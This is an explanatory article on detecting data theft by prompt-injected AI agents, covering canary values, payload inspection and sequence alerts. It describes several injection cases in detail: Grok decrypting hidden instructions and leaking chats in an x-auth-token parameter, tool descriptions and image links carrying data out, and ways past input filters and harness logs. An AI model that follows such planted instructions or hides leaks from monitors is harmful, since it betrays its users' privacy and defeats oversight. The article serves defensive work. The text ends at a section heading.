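# Detecting data theft by hijacked AI agents in their outbound requests: canary values, payload inspection and sequence alerts

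## How a hijacked agent sends data out

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a person's behalf, for example by opening web pages, running code, reading files or sending email. Agents spend much of their time reading material that strangers wrote, and an attacker who plants instructions in that material can sometimes get the agent to follow them. The attacker can then have the agent collect its user's conversation, passwords or files and send them to a computer the attacker controls, which security engineers call exfiltration. Defenders can try to catch the hostile instructions in what the agent reads, or they can watch what it sends out. The second approach is attractive because any theft has to end in some outbound act, however the agent was hijacked.

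### Agents, harnesses and context

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. At each step, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, often a few facts about the user's account, and the conversation so far. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the page-opening tool and a web address. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. A simple request like "summarise this page" can take several of these rounds, and the user may see only the last.

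So the user's private details and a stranger's web page end up in the same context. Opening a web page can also send data out. A web address can include named values, called query parameters, after a question mark; a search engine typically receives the words of a search this way. Whoever runs the server that receives the request can read the whole address. An agent can therefore send out the contents of a conversation using a tool that most people would think of as a tool for reading.

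### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) explains that the attack works because models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from an attacker's. The harness can label which text came from the user and which from a web page, but the model processes those labels as more text, so they don't reliably stop it from following instructions in the page.

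Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for data such as a surname. Programmers largely fixed that problem by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels. A language model receives both through one channel, its context, which is a large part of why experts have warned, as Arntz recalls, that prompt injection may never be fixed. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* says that the leading models handle hostile web pages better than they used to, but that the problem is far from resolved.

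A successful injection can leak private data only if the agent has access to that data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can contact the outside world. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about these attacks for years, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, he finds all three conditions in ordinary chats with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Claude has memories of the user's past conversations, and its web tool can both bring in hostile text and carry data out in the addresses it opens. Anthropic restricts the tool to exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's companion search tool returned. This should stop an attacker from having Claude compose a new address with private text inside it. Willison had admired the design, but in July 2026 he wrote about a hole that Ayush Paul had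 found in it.

Hostile instructions can also reach an agent through the description of a third-party tool, as well as through web pages. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, published in April 2025, describes a demonstration of this. The harness loads tool descriptions into the context as soon as the agent connects to the tool's server, before the user has asked for anything. The agent then sent the conversation out as the argument of a call to the malicious tool, without opening any web page. The post also explains why someone would want a stranger's chats. People paste access keys and database passwords into them while troubleshooting, and they discuss unreleased products and medical and legal matters. A malicious tool that stays installed can keep collecting this information for months.

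### The Grok case

The web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, can browse and can run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing programs. On August 20, 2026, the security firm Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft*, which describes how a single web page could make Grok send its user's conversation to an outsider. The firm withheld the working text of the attack, but its description is detailed enough to reconstruct the trace a monitor would have recorded, meaning the time-ordered record of what the agent read, ran and sent.

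| Event in the trace | How it looks taken alone |
|---|---|
| The user asks Grok to summarise a web page | An everyday request |
| Grok fetches the page, which contains a block of encrypted data | A normal page load; many pages contain strings no person can read |
| Grok runs Python code that decrypts the block | Routine use of the code tool |
| Grok opens two more addresses, which carry a parameter named x-auth-token | Following up a link, with what appears to be a login credential attached |

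The value in that parameter contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt the user had typed in the conversation. The parameter's name disguises this fairly well, because web services commonly use it for the long, meaningless string that proves a visitor has logged in, so an engineer skimming a log would expect an unreadable value there. Grok's reasoning trace, the text the model writes before it acts, recorded Grok assembling the value from those personal details and then opening the addresses.

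The theft is visible only in the resolved arguments, which are the actual values sent after the harness or the model fills in any placeholders. A log that kept only tool names would have missed it, and so would a log that kept the address with placeholders for the name and the prompts.

Adversa AI calls the attack "zero-click" because the user got no warning and no request for confirmation. Most leaks of this kind that researchers have measured also leave the visible answer harmless. The "zero-click" label is slightly generous, though. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) points out that somebody still has to persuade the victim to point Grok at the poisoned page. That is not very difficult, since users often ask the assistant to summarise links.

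Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026) reports about 20 attempts at this attack on the model Grok 4.5 Fast between June and August, of which roughly 40 per cent, or about eight, succeeded. Adversa AI's own post does not give these figures. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent, and the product may have changed over those months. The other attempts failed because Grok made errors in the decryption, not because a safeguard blocked the prompt. On that evidence, Grok's defences were not stopping the attack, and a model that made fewer such errors might well have leaked data more often.

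The stolen material came from the active conversation, although the phrase "chat histories" in Adversa AI's headline could suggest the user's whole archive. A single conversation can still contain sensitive information, and the one in the demonstration was about the user's health. Adversa AI expects greater harm from attacks on agents that write software or handle money, because they routinely run code and contact outside hosts, and they hold credentials far more valuable than a subscription tier.

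All of this comes from testing by one firm, Adversa AI. The press accounts draw on its report and on statements by its lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, and the firm sells a product that it says blocks the same chain in coding agents. Adversa also tested Grok from outside, so it inferred from Grok's behavior that the harness lacks an effective limit on where data may go, a request for consent, and a record of where each piece of text came from. The first two inferences look safe enough, since the addresses did open and no request for consent appeared.

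### Disclosure, and an earlier leak

Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on June 3, 2026, both directly and through xAI's programme on HackerOne, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix. Adversa wrote again on August 4 and August 10 and got no reply. The attack still worked on August 19, and Adversa published its findings the next day. SpaceX did not answer The Register's request for comment, and Arntz wrote on August 25 that xAI had taken no action. As of late August 2026, the latest date on record, the flaw was still open, with no public patch and no reported use of the attack by criminals. By November, the maker of Grok's coding agent was called SpaceXSI, according to *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026), which covers a different leak.

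xAI had received a similar report before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a post from December 2024, describes an image containing hostile instructions that made Grok leak the user's chat messages and IP address. Three volunteers tried it on their own accounts, and it worked the first time for each. Between the initial report and the later test, xAI had added the user's name, handle and region to Grok's system prompt, so a hijacked Grok always had at least those to leak, even at the start of a conversation. The company saw no practical impact and closed the ticket. Willison's post of the same title relays the researcher's complaint that xAI had closed all the reported issues as "Informational". Much of what the 2026 attack collected is the same kind of account detail as the name, handle and region in that prompt.

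Adversa AI also tried its technique on Google's Gemini. Using encrypted text, it got the model to produce material that safety filters normally suppress, but it did not get Gemini to leak personal data. Utevsky told The Register that the Grok scenario fails on Gemini because Gemini's Python environment has no access to external websites.

### Why scanning the incoming page did not help

Companies that run agents commonly use a classifier to check incoming text for hostile instructions before it reaches the model. Such a classifier would have missed the instructions in the Grok attack because they were encrypted. The page also contained the means to decrypt them, but a classifier only examines the text as written and does not run the decryption.

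Attackers have long disguised instructions with simpler encodings such as base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A language model can often read these directly, and a filter can decode them with little computation. But no amount of training on text lets a model read strong modern encryption, so it has to run decryption code in its sandbox. Grok decrypted the instructions this way, after the page had passed inspection.

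By then the hostile instructions also appeared to come from a different source, because they reached the model as the output of a program it had just run. Adversa AI argues that the model trusts such output more than it would trust the same words on a web page, and describes the sandbox as a channel for laundering trust. The firm offers no controlled comparison, so it is hard to say how much this extra trust contributed. The failure can be explained without it, since the readable instructions entered the context at a point the page filter did not check.

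Scanning tool output as well as incoming pages would help a harness stop this attack. Adversa AI says its own product stopped the attack chain in a coding agent when the decrypted text appeared. Utevsky told The Register that the problem goes deeper, because a filter inspects one string at a time while an agent acts on what its programs assemble from many. An attacker might spread the malicious meaning across several strings, each harmless by itself. His team has not demonstrated this, but he sees nothing that rules it out. A harness also cannot simply refuse every page that contains encrypted data and instructions for decrypting it. Adversa AI recommends reviewing such pages, but never blocking them because of that combination.

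### Three ways to watch the way out

Although the attack was concealed on the way in, Grok still ended up contacting a stranger's server with its user's conversation in the address. Three kinds of detector look for leaks in such outbound requests. A canary value is a unique string with no legitimate use, which the defender plants in the conversation. If it appears in an outbound request, the surrounding text has leaked. Payload inspection examines the content of the request. In Grok's case, it would have had to recognise a name, a place, a subscription tier and a series of typed prompts inside something called a token. A sequence alert goes off when individually unremarkable actions occur in a suspicious order and connection, such as fetching an unknown page, decrypting part of it and then navigating to a new host. Adversa AI recommends this approach over judging any single payload.

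## Where an outbound request can be inspected

After the model generates a request to open an address, the data passes through the harness, a program on some machine, and at least one network before it reaches an outside server. A defender can monitor the request at any of these points, and which of the three detectors can work depends largely on the point chosen. Often the customer cannot choose, because the vendor runs the agent on its own servers.

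### The harness

Just before the harness carries out a tool call, it has the tool's name, the resolved arguments and the conversation so far, all in readable form. No other place on the customer's side has as much information about the request. Adversa AI advises recording a trace with resolved arguments for every session, because investigators otherwise can't establish what the agent read before it acted.

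Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, an article from the monitoring company Datadog, lists four moments when harness code can run a check: before the first model call, before a tool call, after the tool's result comes back, and before the final answer goes to the user. A check before the tool call can stop a request as well as record it. In Datadog's demonstration, each check took about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, and one short task needed six of them, so the user waited an extra ten seconds. These checks had a separate service evaluate the conversation. A plain search for a known string would be far quicker.

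The harness cannot inspect the requests sent by a program that a tool starts. If the agent asks its code runner to execute a script, the resolved argument is the script, and the request that the script later sends may contain values that don't appear in it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a hijacked agent leaves a scheduled job on the machine. An hour later the operating system starts the job, which connects to the attacker. The agent software's own log contains the call that created the job but not the connection.

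Only the people who write or configure the harness can put a monitor in it. A company that builds its own agent can add one freely, but a company that buys a finished agent can add one only where the vendor provides hooks.

### The sandbox or host

A monitor on the machine where the tools run can record what they do. AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues built, uses eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small programs to the operating system without altering the applications. Some of AgentLoupe's probes record when a process starts, opens a file or makes a connection. Others attach to the encryption library and copy outgoing text just before the library encrypts it and replies just after the library decrypts them, so the monitor can read encrypted traffic without breaking the encryption.

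AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model, then copies the label onto the processes, files and connections that follow from it. In the scheduled-job test, the label stayed with the script file until the job ran, so the tool could trace the late connection back to the exchange that caused it. According to Bao and colleagues, *AgentSight* (2025), an earlier monitor built on the same kind of probes, could not have traced it because it follows only the agent's process and its descendants. AgentLoupe lengthened three coding tasks by 4.5 to 8 per cent. Its accuracy is much less certain because the evaluation covers only two attack cases, and nobody has measured how often the labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to follow a real connection.

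The tool keeps only text that it recognises as prompts, responses or tool calls. To serve as a leak detector, it would also have to keep and search ordinary web requests. Programs that use a different encryption library need their own probes.

Installing such a monitor requires administrator rights on the machine, which a company normally has on its own laptops and cloud servers. Lighter host monitors collect much less data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a Windows detector that identifies which process is communicating with which AI service and deliberately never reads content. This is enough to find an unapproved agent on a laptop, but not to determine whether the agent has leaked anything.

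### The network proxy

A proxy is a server that relays traffic between an organisation's machines and the internet. The network team can run one without changing the agent, but almost all web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. TLS leaves visible the destination's numerical address, the timing, the amount of data and usually the host name. It encrypts the rest of the web address, including the query parameters, and the body of the request. A proxy on the path of Grok's requests would have recorded connections to an unfamiliar host, but not the conversation inside the supposed token.

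Even the host name is getting harder to obtain. Canale and Soulis note that Encrypted Client Hello, a published TLS extension, conceals it, although name lookups and server addresses may still reveal the destination. They add that a network monitor can't tell which process opened a connection, so an approved application and a stray script that call the same service look identical. Laptops also spend much of their time outside the monitored network.

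To read the requests themselves, an organisation needs a decrypting proxy. The agent's program makes an encrypted connection to the proxy, which decrypts the request, inspects it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. A program would normally refuse the first connection, because the proxy has no certificate from a recognised authority proving that it is the destination. So the organisation has to create its own certificate authority and make every machine trust it. Python environments and containers often keep separate lists of trusted authorities, which an administrator has to update too. The organisation must also force the agent's traffic through the proxy.

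Some programs accept only one particular certificate and stop working behind a decrypting proxy, so administrators tend to exempt them, and their traffic goes uninspected. The proxy also holds everyone's passwords and private messages in readable form, which makes it a tempting target for attackers. It removes only the TLS layer, so any data the agent encrypted or encoded before sending stays that way.

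### What encrypted traffic still gives away

An observer can often tell which agent produced encrypted traffic without decrypting it. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded only the size and timing of encrypted packets between users and agents. Their classifier identified which of 50 agents produced the traffic with an F1-score of 0.866. This score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The method works because agents produce recognisable traffic patterns. A web search, for instance, produces one burst during retrieval and another during the summary.

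In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified, with 97.7 per cent accuracy on average across the models, which of ten models was answering. For teams of agents, they identified which of ten types of task was under way with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that websites can also identify some visiting web agents, most clearly one called Browser Use, from details of how they set up their connections.

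None of this shows what an agent leaked. The classifiers choose from a list of agents, models or tasks learned in advance, and a request containing a weather query can have the same size and timing as one containing a password. The observers were also in the wrong place to catch a theft. Zhang and colleagues recorded traffic between the user and the agent, and Pouryousef and colleagues recorded traffic to and from the models, but stolen data leaves on a separate connection to the attacker.

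One apparent exception is work by Weiss and colleagues, cited by Canale and Soulis, that reconstructed 27 per cent of AI assistants' responses from encrypted traffic. Those assistants sent their answers a few letters at a time, so the packet sizes revealed the lengths of successive word fragments. A web address containing a stolen conversation normally goes out in one piece, so it has no such pattern. Fingerprints are therefore useful to a network team mainly for discovering that an agent is running somewhere unexpected.

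### When the vendor hosts the agent

With a hosted agent such as Grok, the harness, the sandbox and the outbound connection are all in the vendor's data centre, so only the vendor can monitor them. When an employee asks the agent to summarise a page, the employee's computer exchanges messages only with the vendor. The vendor's servers fetch the page and make any later request to an attacker. Even a decrypting proxy in the customer's office would show an ordinary question followed by a harmless summary. Canale and Soulis exclude cloud-hosted agents from their study because such agents leave no footprint on the laptop.

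Vendors offer customers some settings, but these are a weak substitute for a monitor. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that hostile instructions made Rovo, Atlassian's workplace agent, send out an organisation's work tickets and internal documents even though the organisation had restricted web search.

The vendor can do better because it has both the conversation and the request. Anthropic's limits on the addresses Claude may open depend on having both. A customer can only work with the records the vendor exports, so the time to ask is before signing the contract. Adversa AI suggests asking whether the agent can refuse tool calls whose arguments come from fetched content. A customer that hopes to run its own detectors would also need traces with resolved arguments.

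When a company runs its own harness but rents the model over the internet, the model's provider receives the context at each step and generates every tool call, so it could search both for signs of theft. The provider can't see values that the harness fills in afterwards, or what the tools do.

### When the user's browser sends the data

Some leaks involve no outbound tool call. Many assistants can include images in their answers by writing a link to each image, which the user's browser fetches automatically. If a hijacked agent puts private text in that link, the browser sends the text to whoever runs the image's server.

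Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a January 2026 case involving Superhuman, an email product with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hostile instructions in one message caused the assistant to leak the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, through an image link in its answer. Superhuman's page had a content security policy, a list of hosts from which the browser may load images, but the list included docs.google.com. The attacker had set up a Google Form there, and Google Forms stores data sent to it in a web address. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

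A check on tool calls would have shown only an agent reading mail, as its user had asked. A monitor on the agent's machine would have shown no connection to the attacker's form, because the user's browser made it. On the user's network, the request would have looked like an ordinary visit to Google Docs unless a proxy decrypted it. The best place to catch this leak was in the harness or on the vendor's servers, by checking the finished answer, which contained both the link and the private text in readable form.

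The browser can also make its request long after the agent has finished. In May 2026 Willison described a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. The email could contain external images, and the data leaked when the user opened it. The agent's trace would have recorded only an email to the user.

On December 3, 2026, Simonovich disclosed three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing its user (*ReLeak*, 2026). The data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which adds that a documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox had failed. Microsoft fixed all three between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers know of no criminal use. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains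 that in the image version, the user's browser sent the data to the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so the first destination in a network log could look harmless.

In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an earlier Copilot flaw that had prompted similar concern. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advised administrators to review abnormal connections to Bing's image service. Without decryption, they would see little more than the number, timing and size of those connections.

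### When the check has no history

A monitor in the right place can still receive too little information. Matsuzaki gives the example of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service in which Amazon runs the agent's main loop and the customer supplies the functions that carry out tool calls. The customer can put a check inside such a function, but according to Matsuzaki, the function receives only the current call's details and arguments, not the user's original request or the results of earlier calls.

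Datadog tested this with a scenario in which a user asks for a summary of an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The issue contains a hostile instruction, and the agent obeys it by calling another tool that returns a password-like secret. The agent has legitimate uses for that tool, so the call is suspicious only because the user wanted a summary and the agent had just read a stranger's text.

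The check inside the function recognised the dummy secret once the tool had returned it. Datadog had switched blocking off to watch the whole attack, and the secret appeared in the final answer. When Datadog repeated the attack in its own harness, with the full conversation available, its product also flagged the call for the secret before the tool ran. Datadog sells that product, and a single staged attack can't measure how often it raises false alarms. Still, the test shows that the missing history delayed detection until after the tool had returned the secret. A customer could recover some of that history by logging every call and grouping the calls by session, provided the platform supplies an identifier to group them by.

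A canary check doesn't need history, because it only looks for a known string in the current request. Payload inspection can often work without history too, though comparing the payload with the conversation helps. A sequence alert needs a record of earlier steps.

| Detector | What it must read | Harness, or the vendor's servers for a hosted agent | Sandbox or host | Network proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
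| Canary values | The text of the request, plus the list of planted values | Yes, if it checks answers as well as tool calls | Yes, if the monitor copies text before encryption | Only with decryption |
| Payload inspection | The text of the request, preferably with the conversation for comparison | Yes, if it checks answers as well as tool calls | Yes, if the monitor copies text before encryption | Only with decryption, and usually without the conversation |
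| Sequence alerts | What the agent read, ran and sent, in order | Yes, if the check receives the whole trace | Partly; it also needs the exchanges with the model to explain the actions | No; it has no record of code that ran between requests |

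## Canary values planted in the conversation

To plant a canary value, the harness adds a string to the conversation the model reads, such as 32 random letters and digits after one of the user's messages. The user did not write the string, and no tool or legitimate website needs it.

A canary value in conversation history is a string that the defender generates for a single session, places only in that session's context, and searches for in everything the agent sends out. A match is evidence that the agent copied text from that context, but not of who caused it to do so. Finding no match proves little, because the agent may have sent a part of the conversation that held no canary.

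### Devices that are easy to confuse with it

A fake credential raises an alarm only when somebody tries to use it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes a large trial of this method by the security firm Dragos, which planted fake secrets in about two million prompts and sent them to AI services. Some of the secrets were access keys for Amazon's cloud, which, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), were real but opened only empty accounts that logged every action. Dragos therefore did not need to observe the theft, which took place inside other companies. But a thief who reads a stolen prompt and ignores the key triggers no alarm. If the monitor can read the outbound request, a canary in the conversation can raise an alarm while the data is leaving, however the thief plans to use it.

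Developers sometimes put a unique marker in the system prompt and search the model's answers for it, to find out whether a user has persuaded the model to repeat its instructions. The matching works the same way as for a conversation canary, but the marker protects the developer's text, so it doesn't detect a theft that takes only the user's messages.

A text watermark is a slight statistical bias in a model's word choices that a detector can pick up over a long enough passage. It helps establish that a model wrote the text. It can't protect the user's own messages, because the model didn't write them, and it normally doesn't identify which conversation a passage came from.

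### From honeytokens to prompts

The older name for planted decoy data is honeytoken, after the honeypot, a computer set up to be broken into. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word on February 21, 2003, in a mailing-list discussion about intrusion detection, and Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded it to honeypot researchers the same day. In April, Spitzner (2003), in *Honeytokens and detection*, suggested adding worthless numbers to databases of credit cards and social security numbers, because some recent thefts had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. Herzog (2003), replying in *Honeytokens and detection*, described something close to the design that defenders now use for agents. Herzog wrote that if an intruder downloads a thousand names, a system watching the network can raise an alarm when it sees the planted one.

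Spitzner published a full article that July. *Honeytokens*, a summary by martyros on the news site Slashdot, repeats the article's best-known example, a hospital record for a nonexistent patient named "John F. Kennedy". No staff member has a reason to open that record, so opening it is enough to raise suspicion. This does not carry over to agents, because a model reads its entire context at every step, including any canaries. Only sending a canary out can count as a warning.

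### Generating the value

The planted number has to be unique enough to keep false positives down, as Spitzner pointed out in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* when the idea first came up. A random 128-bit value easily meets this condition, since there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Written in hexadecimal, it takes 32 characters.

A very large company might check a billion requests a day, each 10,000 characters long, against a million live 128-bit canaries. That makes 10^9 × 10^4 × 10^6 = 10^19 comparisons a day. Even if all the traffic were random hexadecimal text, the expected number of accidental matches would be 10^19 ÷ (3.4 × 10^38), or about 3 × 10^-20 a day. With eight-character (32-bit) canaries, it would be over two billion a day.

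Two sessions are also very unlikely to get the same canary. With 128-bit values, the chance of any match among a trillion sessions is about 1.5 × 10^-15. These figures assume a proper random number generator. The harness should not ask the language model to make up the string, because a model's output favours some patterns even when the prompt asks for a random string.

The harness can also compute the value with a keyed function such as HMAC, which combines a secret key with a message, here the session's identifier. Nobody can predict the result without the key, and a 128-bit result is as unlikely to occur by chance as a random value of the same length. The defender doesn't have to store a canary for every session, since any machine with the key can compute it again. But someone who steals the key can compute every canary, including those for future sessions.

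### Placing it where a thief will copy it

The harness could put a canary in the system prompt, the account record, the memory store or the user's messages. The right choice depends on what a thief is likely to take. Adversa AI explains that the hostile instructions in the Grok attack had Grok fill in a template with chosen account details and the user's prompts. We can work out from this where a canary would have had to be for Grok to copy it.

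| Place of the canary | Would it have been in the stolen data? |
|---|---|
| On its own line in the system prompt | No. The template asked for the user's details and prompts, not the operator's instructions |
| In a separate field of the account record, such as an invented reference number | Probably not, because the template named the details it wanted |
| Inside a field that the attack took, for example after the subscription tier | Yes, if Grok copied the field exactly |
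| At the end of every user message | Yes, if Grok copied the messages exactly |
| In a memory saved from an earlier conversation | No. The prompts came from the active conversation |

The first row needs a qualification, because Grok's system prompt contained some of the user's account details when Embrace The Red tested it in 2024. If it still did in 2026, some of the stolen details came from there. Even so, the attack would not have sent out a canary placed a few lines below them, because it collected particular facts rather than the whole block of text.

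The user's messages are therefore the best place for the canary. Every message should carry it, since another thief may want only the latest one, and harnesses often drop old messages when a conversation gets too long. A 32-character value takes up roughly 20 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text, so canaries in 50 messages would add only about 1,000 tokens to the context.

Stored records should have their own canaries. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) considers agents with a memory tool that returns the user's name, location, contact details and conversation history together. A hijacked agent could easily send out the whole record. If the harness plants a different canary in the memory record, the account record and the messages, a match also shows which of them leaked.

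Adding a canary to a user's messages can lead the model to repeat it in its answer or try to work out what it means. The harness can remove the canary before displaying the answer, but it should first check whether any image links contain the canary. Otherwise, it would erase the evidence of a leak through the user's browser.

### Keeping the list out of the model's reach

The model has to see the canary to copy it, but it should not be able to look up which strings are canaries. If the list is in a file that the agent can open, a hijacked agent can check its outgoing text against it. The list, or the key for keyed values, should therefore be kept in a separate service that receives a piece of text and reports only to the monitor whether it contains a canary.

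*Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (Reti, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for passwords. A website stores decoy passwords, known as honeywords, next to each real one, so an intruder who copies the database still has to guess which entries are real. A separate server, called the honeychecker, raises an alarm when someone logs in with a decoy.

The service can also store a hash, or fingerprint, of each canary instead of the readable value. Nobody can feasibly recover a random 128-bit value from its hash. Because all the canaries have the same length, the monitor can hash every 32-character stretch of a request and check for a match among the stored hashes. A request of 10,000 characters needs 9,969 hashes, which a computer can calculate in milliseconds.

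### Preparing the request and searching it

A plain search finds the canary only if it leaves the agent exactly as the harness planted it. Ordinary software often changes text before sending it, for example by compressing request bodies or replacing many punctuation marks in web addresses with codes that begin with a percent sign. Hexadecimal is a convenient format for a canary partly because it uses only letters and digits, which web-address encoding normally leaves alone.

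Before searching for a canary value, the monitor should normalise the request by undoing, where possible, any encoding or formatting changes that could hide the value. It decompresses the body, decodes percent-encoding and base64, and ignores spaces, punctuation and letter case. It then searches the original text and each decoded version, repeating the process a few times because one encoding may be inside another. It cannot undo encryption without the key.

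A search for a canary can miss it if the text is encoded in Base64. For example, Base64 turns 7f3a into N2YzYQ==, which a search for 7f3a would not match. Base64 also encodes three characters at a time, so the same canary can take three different forms, depending on how many characters precede it. Decoding the complete block before searching avoids both problems. If normalisation produces ten versions of each request, the number of comparisons rises tenfold, but this makes no practical difference to the chance of an accidental match.

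Accepting partial matches raises the risk of accidental ones. A monitor might count any 16 consecutive characters of a canary as a match, in case a server or program cut the request short. A 32-character canary contains 17 such stretches, each with only 64 bits. Under the earlier assumptions, the company with a million live canaries would get about nine accidental matches a day. Comparing each request only with its own session's canary would reduce that to about one every 300 years, but the monitor would then miss fragments of canaries from other conversations.

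### Tracing a match to a session

For each canary, the defender should record the session, the user, and when and where the harness planted it. When a canary matches, the monitor compares the recorded session with the one that sent the request. If they differ, text has moved between conversations, perhaps through a memory store. The monitor cannot read the session from a keyed canary, so it recomputes the value for each possible session until one matches, which would take seconds for a few million sessions.

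Dragos put unique secrets in every prompt so that it could trace each attempt to use one to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting, KBY Technologies reports. One secret was a web link in a prompt sent to a Chinese AI laboratory's model. Someone posted the link in a workplace chat 24 days later, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have taken the rest from a stored copy of the prompt. Defenders therefore need to keep canary records long after a session ends, and should disclose only part of a value when reporting a leak.

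### Copies that are supposed to leave

The provider of a rented model receives the canary with the rest of the context at every step, so a monitor that didn't exempt the provider would raise an alarm as soon as the user typed anything. Logging services, memory stores, backups and sub-agents (agents that the first one starts to handle part of a job) also receive legitimate copies.

Exempting a whole host name is too broad. As the Superhuman leak showed, an attacker can receive data through a trusted host, and a model provider's servers accept data from many customers. A safer exemption covers only the harness's own connection to one address, using the company's account. Tools that contact the same address should not be exempt. When the harness hands work to a sub-agent, it can add a new canary to the copied text and keep monitoring what the sub-agent sends out. Alerts should refer to a canary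 by an identifier rather than its value, because copying an alert that contains the value into a support ticket may trigger another alert.

Thieves can also steal the exempt copies, and a monitor on the agent's outbound requests will then record only the permitted transfer. Dragos found evidence of such theft at three AI providers, none of which had known about it. In the largest case, the intruder took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred fake keys. Some of the keys came from requests the provider had rejected before running any model, so Dragos infers that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived, though it has not confirmed the cause.

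Companies may not know who receives the exempt copies. Many buy access to models through a gateway, which passes each request to one of several providers. Dragos traced about 2,000 such routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the gateway dropped three providers after the findings. It also withdrew 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution, from its Zero Data Retention category, in which providers promise not to store prompts. A fake credential is the better tool for detecting theft this far from the agent, because it needs no monitor along the route.

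Software often opens links automatically, so a visit to a secret link is less conclusive than an attempt to log in with a fake key, which is much harder to explain innocently. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the incident, reports that the AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests and automatically opened some of them, including addresses in requests marked for Zero Data Retention. That may well have broken a privacy promise, but it is not the same as an intruder stealing the prompts.

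### How many decoys to plant

A thief who wants a password may take one string and leave the rest of the conversation. The defender can prepare for this by planting fake credentials among the real ones and searching outbound requests for them. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for how often that works. The context contains m real credentials and k planted ones, and the attacker, who can't tell them apart, takes one at random. Since k of the m + k strings are decoys, the attacker picks a decoy with probability k/(m + k). The monitor misses a leaked decoy with probability β, so it catches one with probability 1 − β. Multiplying the two gives:

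P(detection) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

Chauhan and Revankar measured a β of 0.01 in a small test. With that value and four real credentials, four decoys give a detection chance of 4/8 × 0.99 = 0.495, and twelve give 12/16 × 0.99 = 0.7425. Reaching 0.90 takes 40 decoys, and adding more cannot raise the chance above 0.99.

This attacker sends out only one string, so the monitor has at most one decoy to find. The formula 1 − β^k, which gives 0.99999999 for four decoys, doesn't apply here because it assumes that each decoy gives the monitor another chance.

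The result is different for an attacker who copies everything. *ContextLeak* (2026) studies malicious tools that induce an agent to pass its entire context to them as arguments. Every canary leaves with the stolen text, so the first factor becomes 1 and a single canary gives a detection chance of 0.99. More canaries help only if the monitor's misses are independent, in which case the chance of missing all four is 0.01^4, or one in 100 million. In practice, an encoding that hides one canary would probably hide the others in the same request, so 0.99 is a safer estimate. Planting more canaries is mainly useful against attackers who take only part of the conversation.

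Chauhan and Revankar call their formula a modelling assumption, not a security theorem. They warn that the factor k/(m + k) can collapse if something in the context links a particular string to a working tool, because the attacker can then pick out the real credential. Their prototype stores the real credentials in a separate table for the tool software and puts decoys in the text the model reads. If the model can see no real credentials, m is zero, and the formula gives 0.99 with even one decoy. Moving real credentials out of the context therefore improves detection more than adding decoys does, and it also leaves no real credentials there to steal.

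The prototype searches the model's written answers but not the arguments of its tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend checking the arguments before the harness runs a call. Grok's leak was in a tool-call argument, so catching it would have required this check.

### One product's implementation

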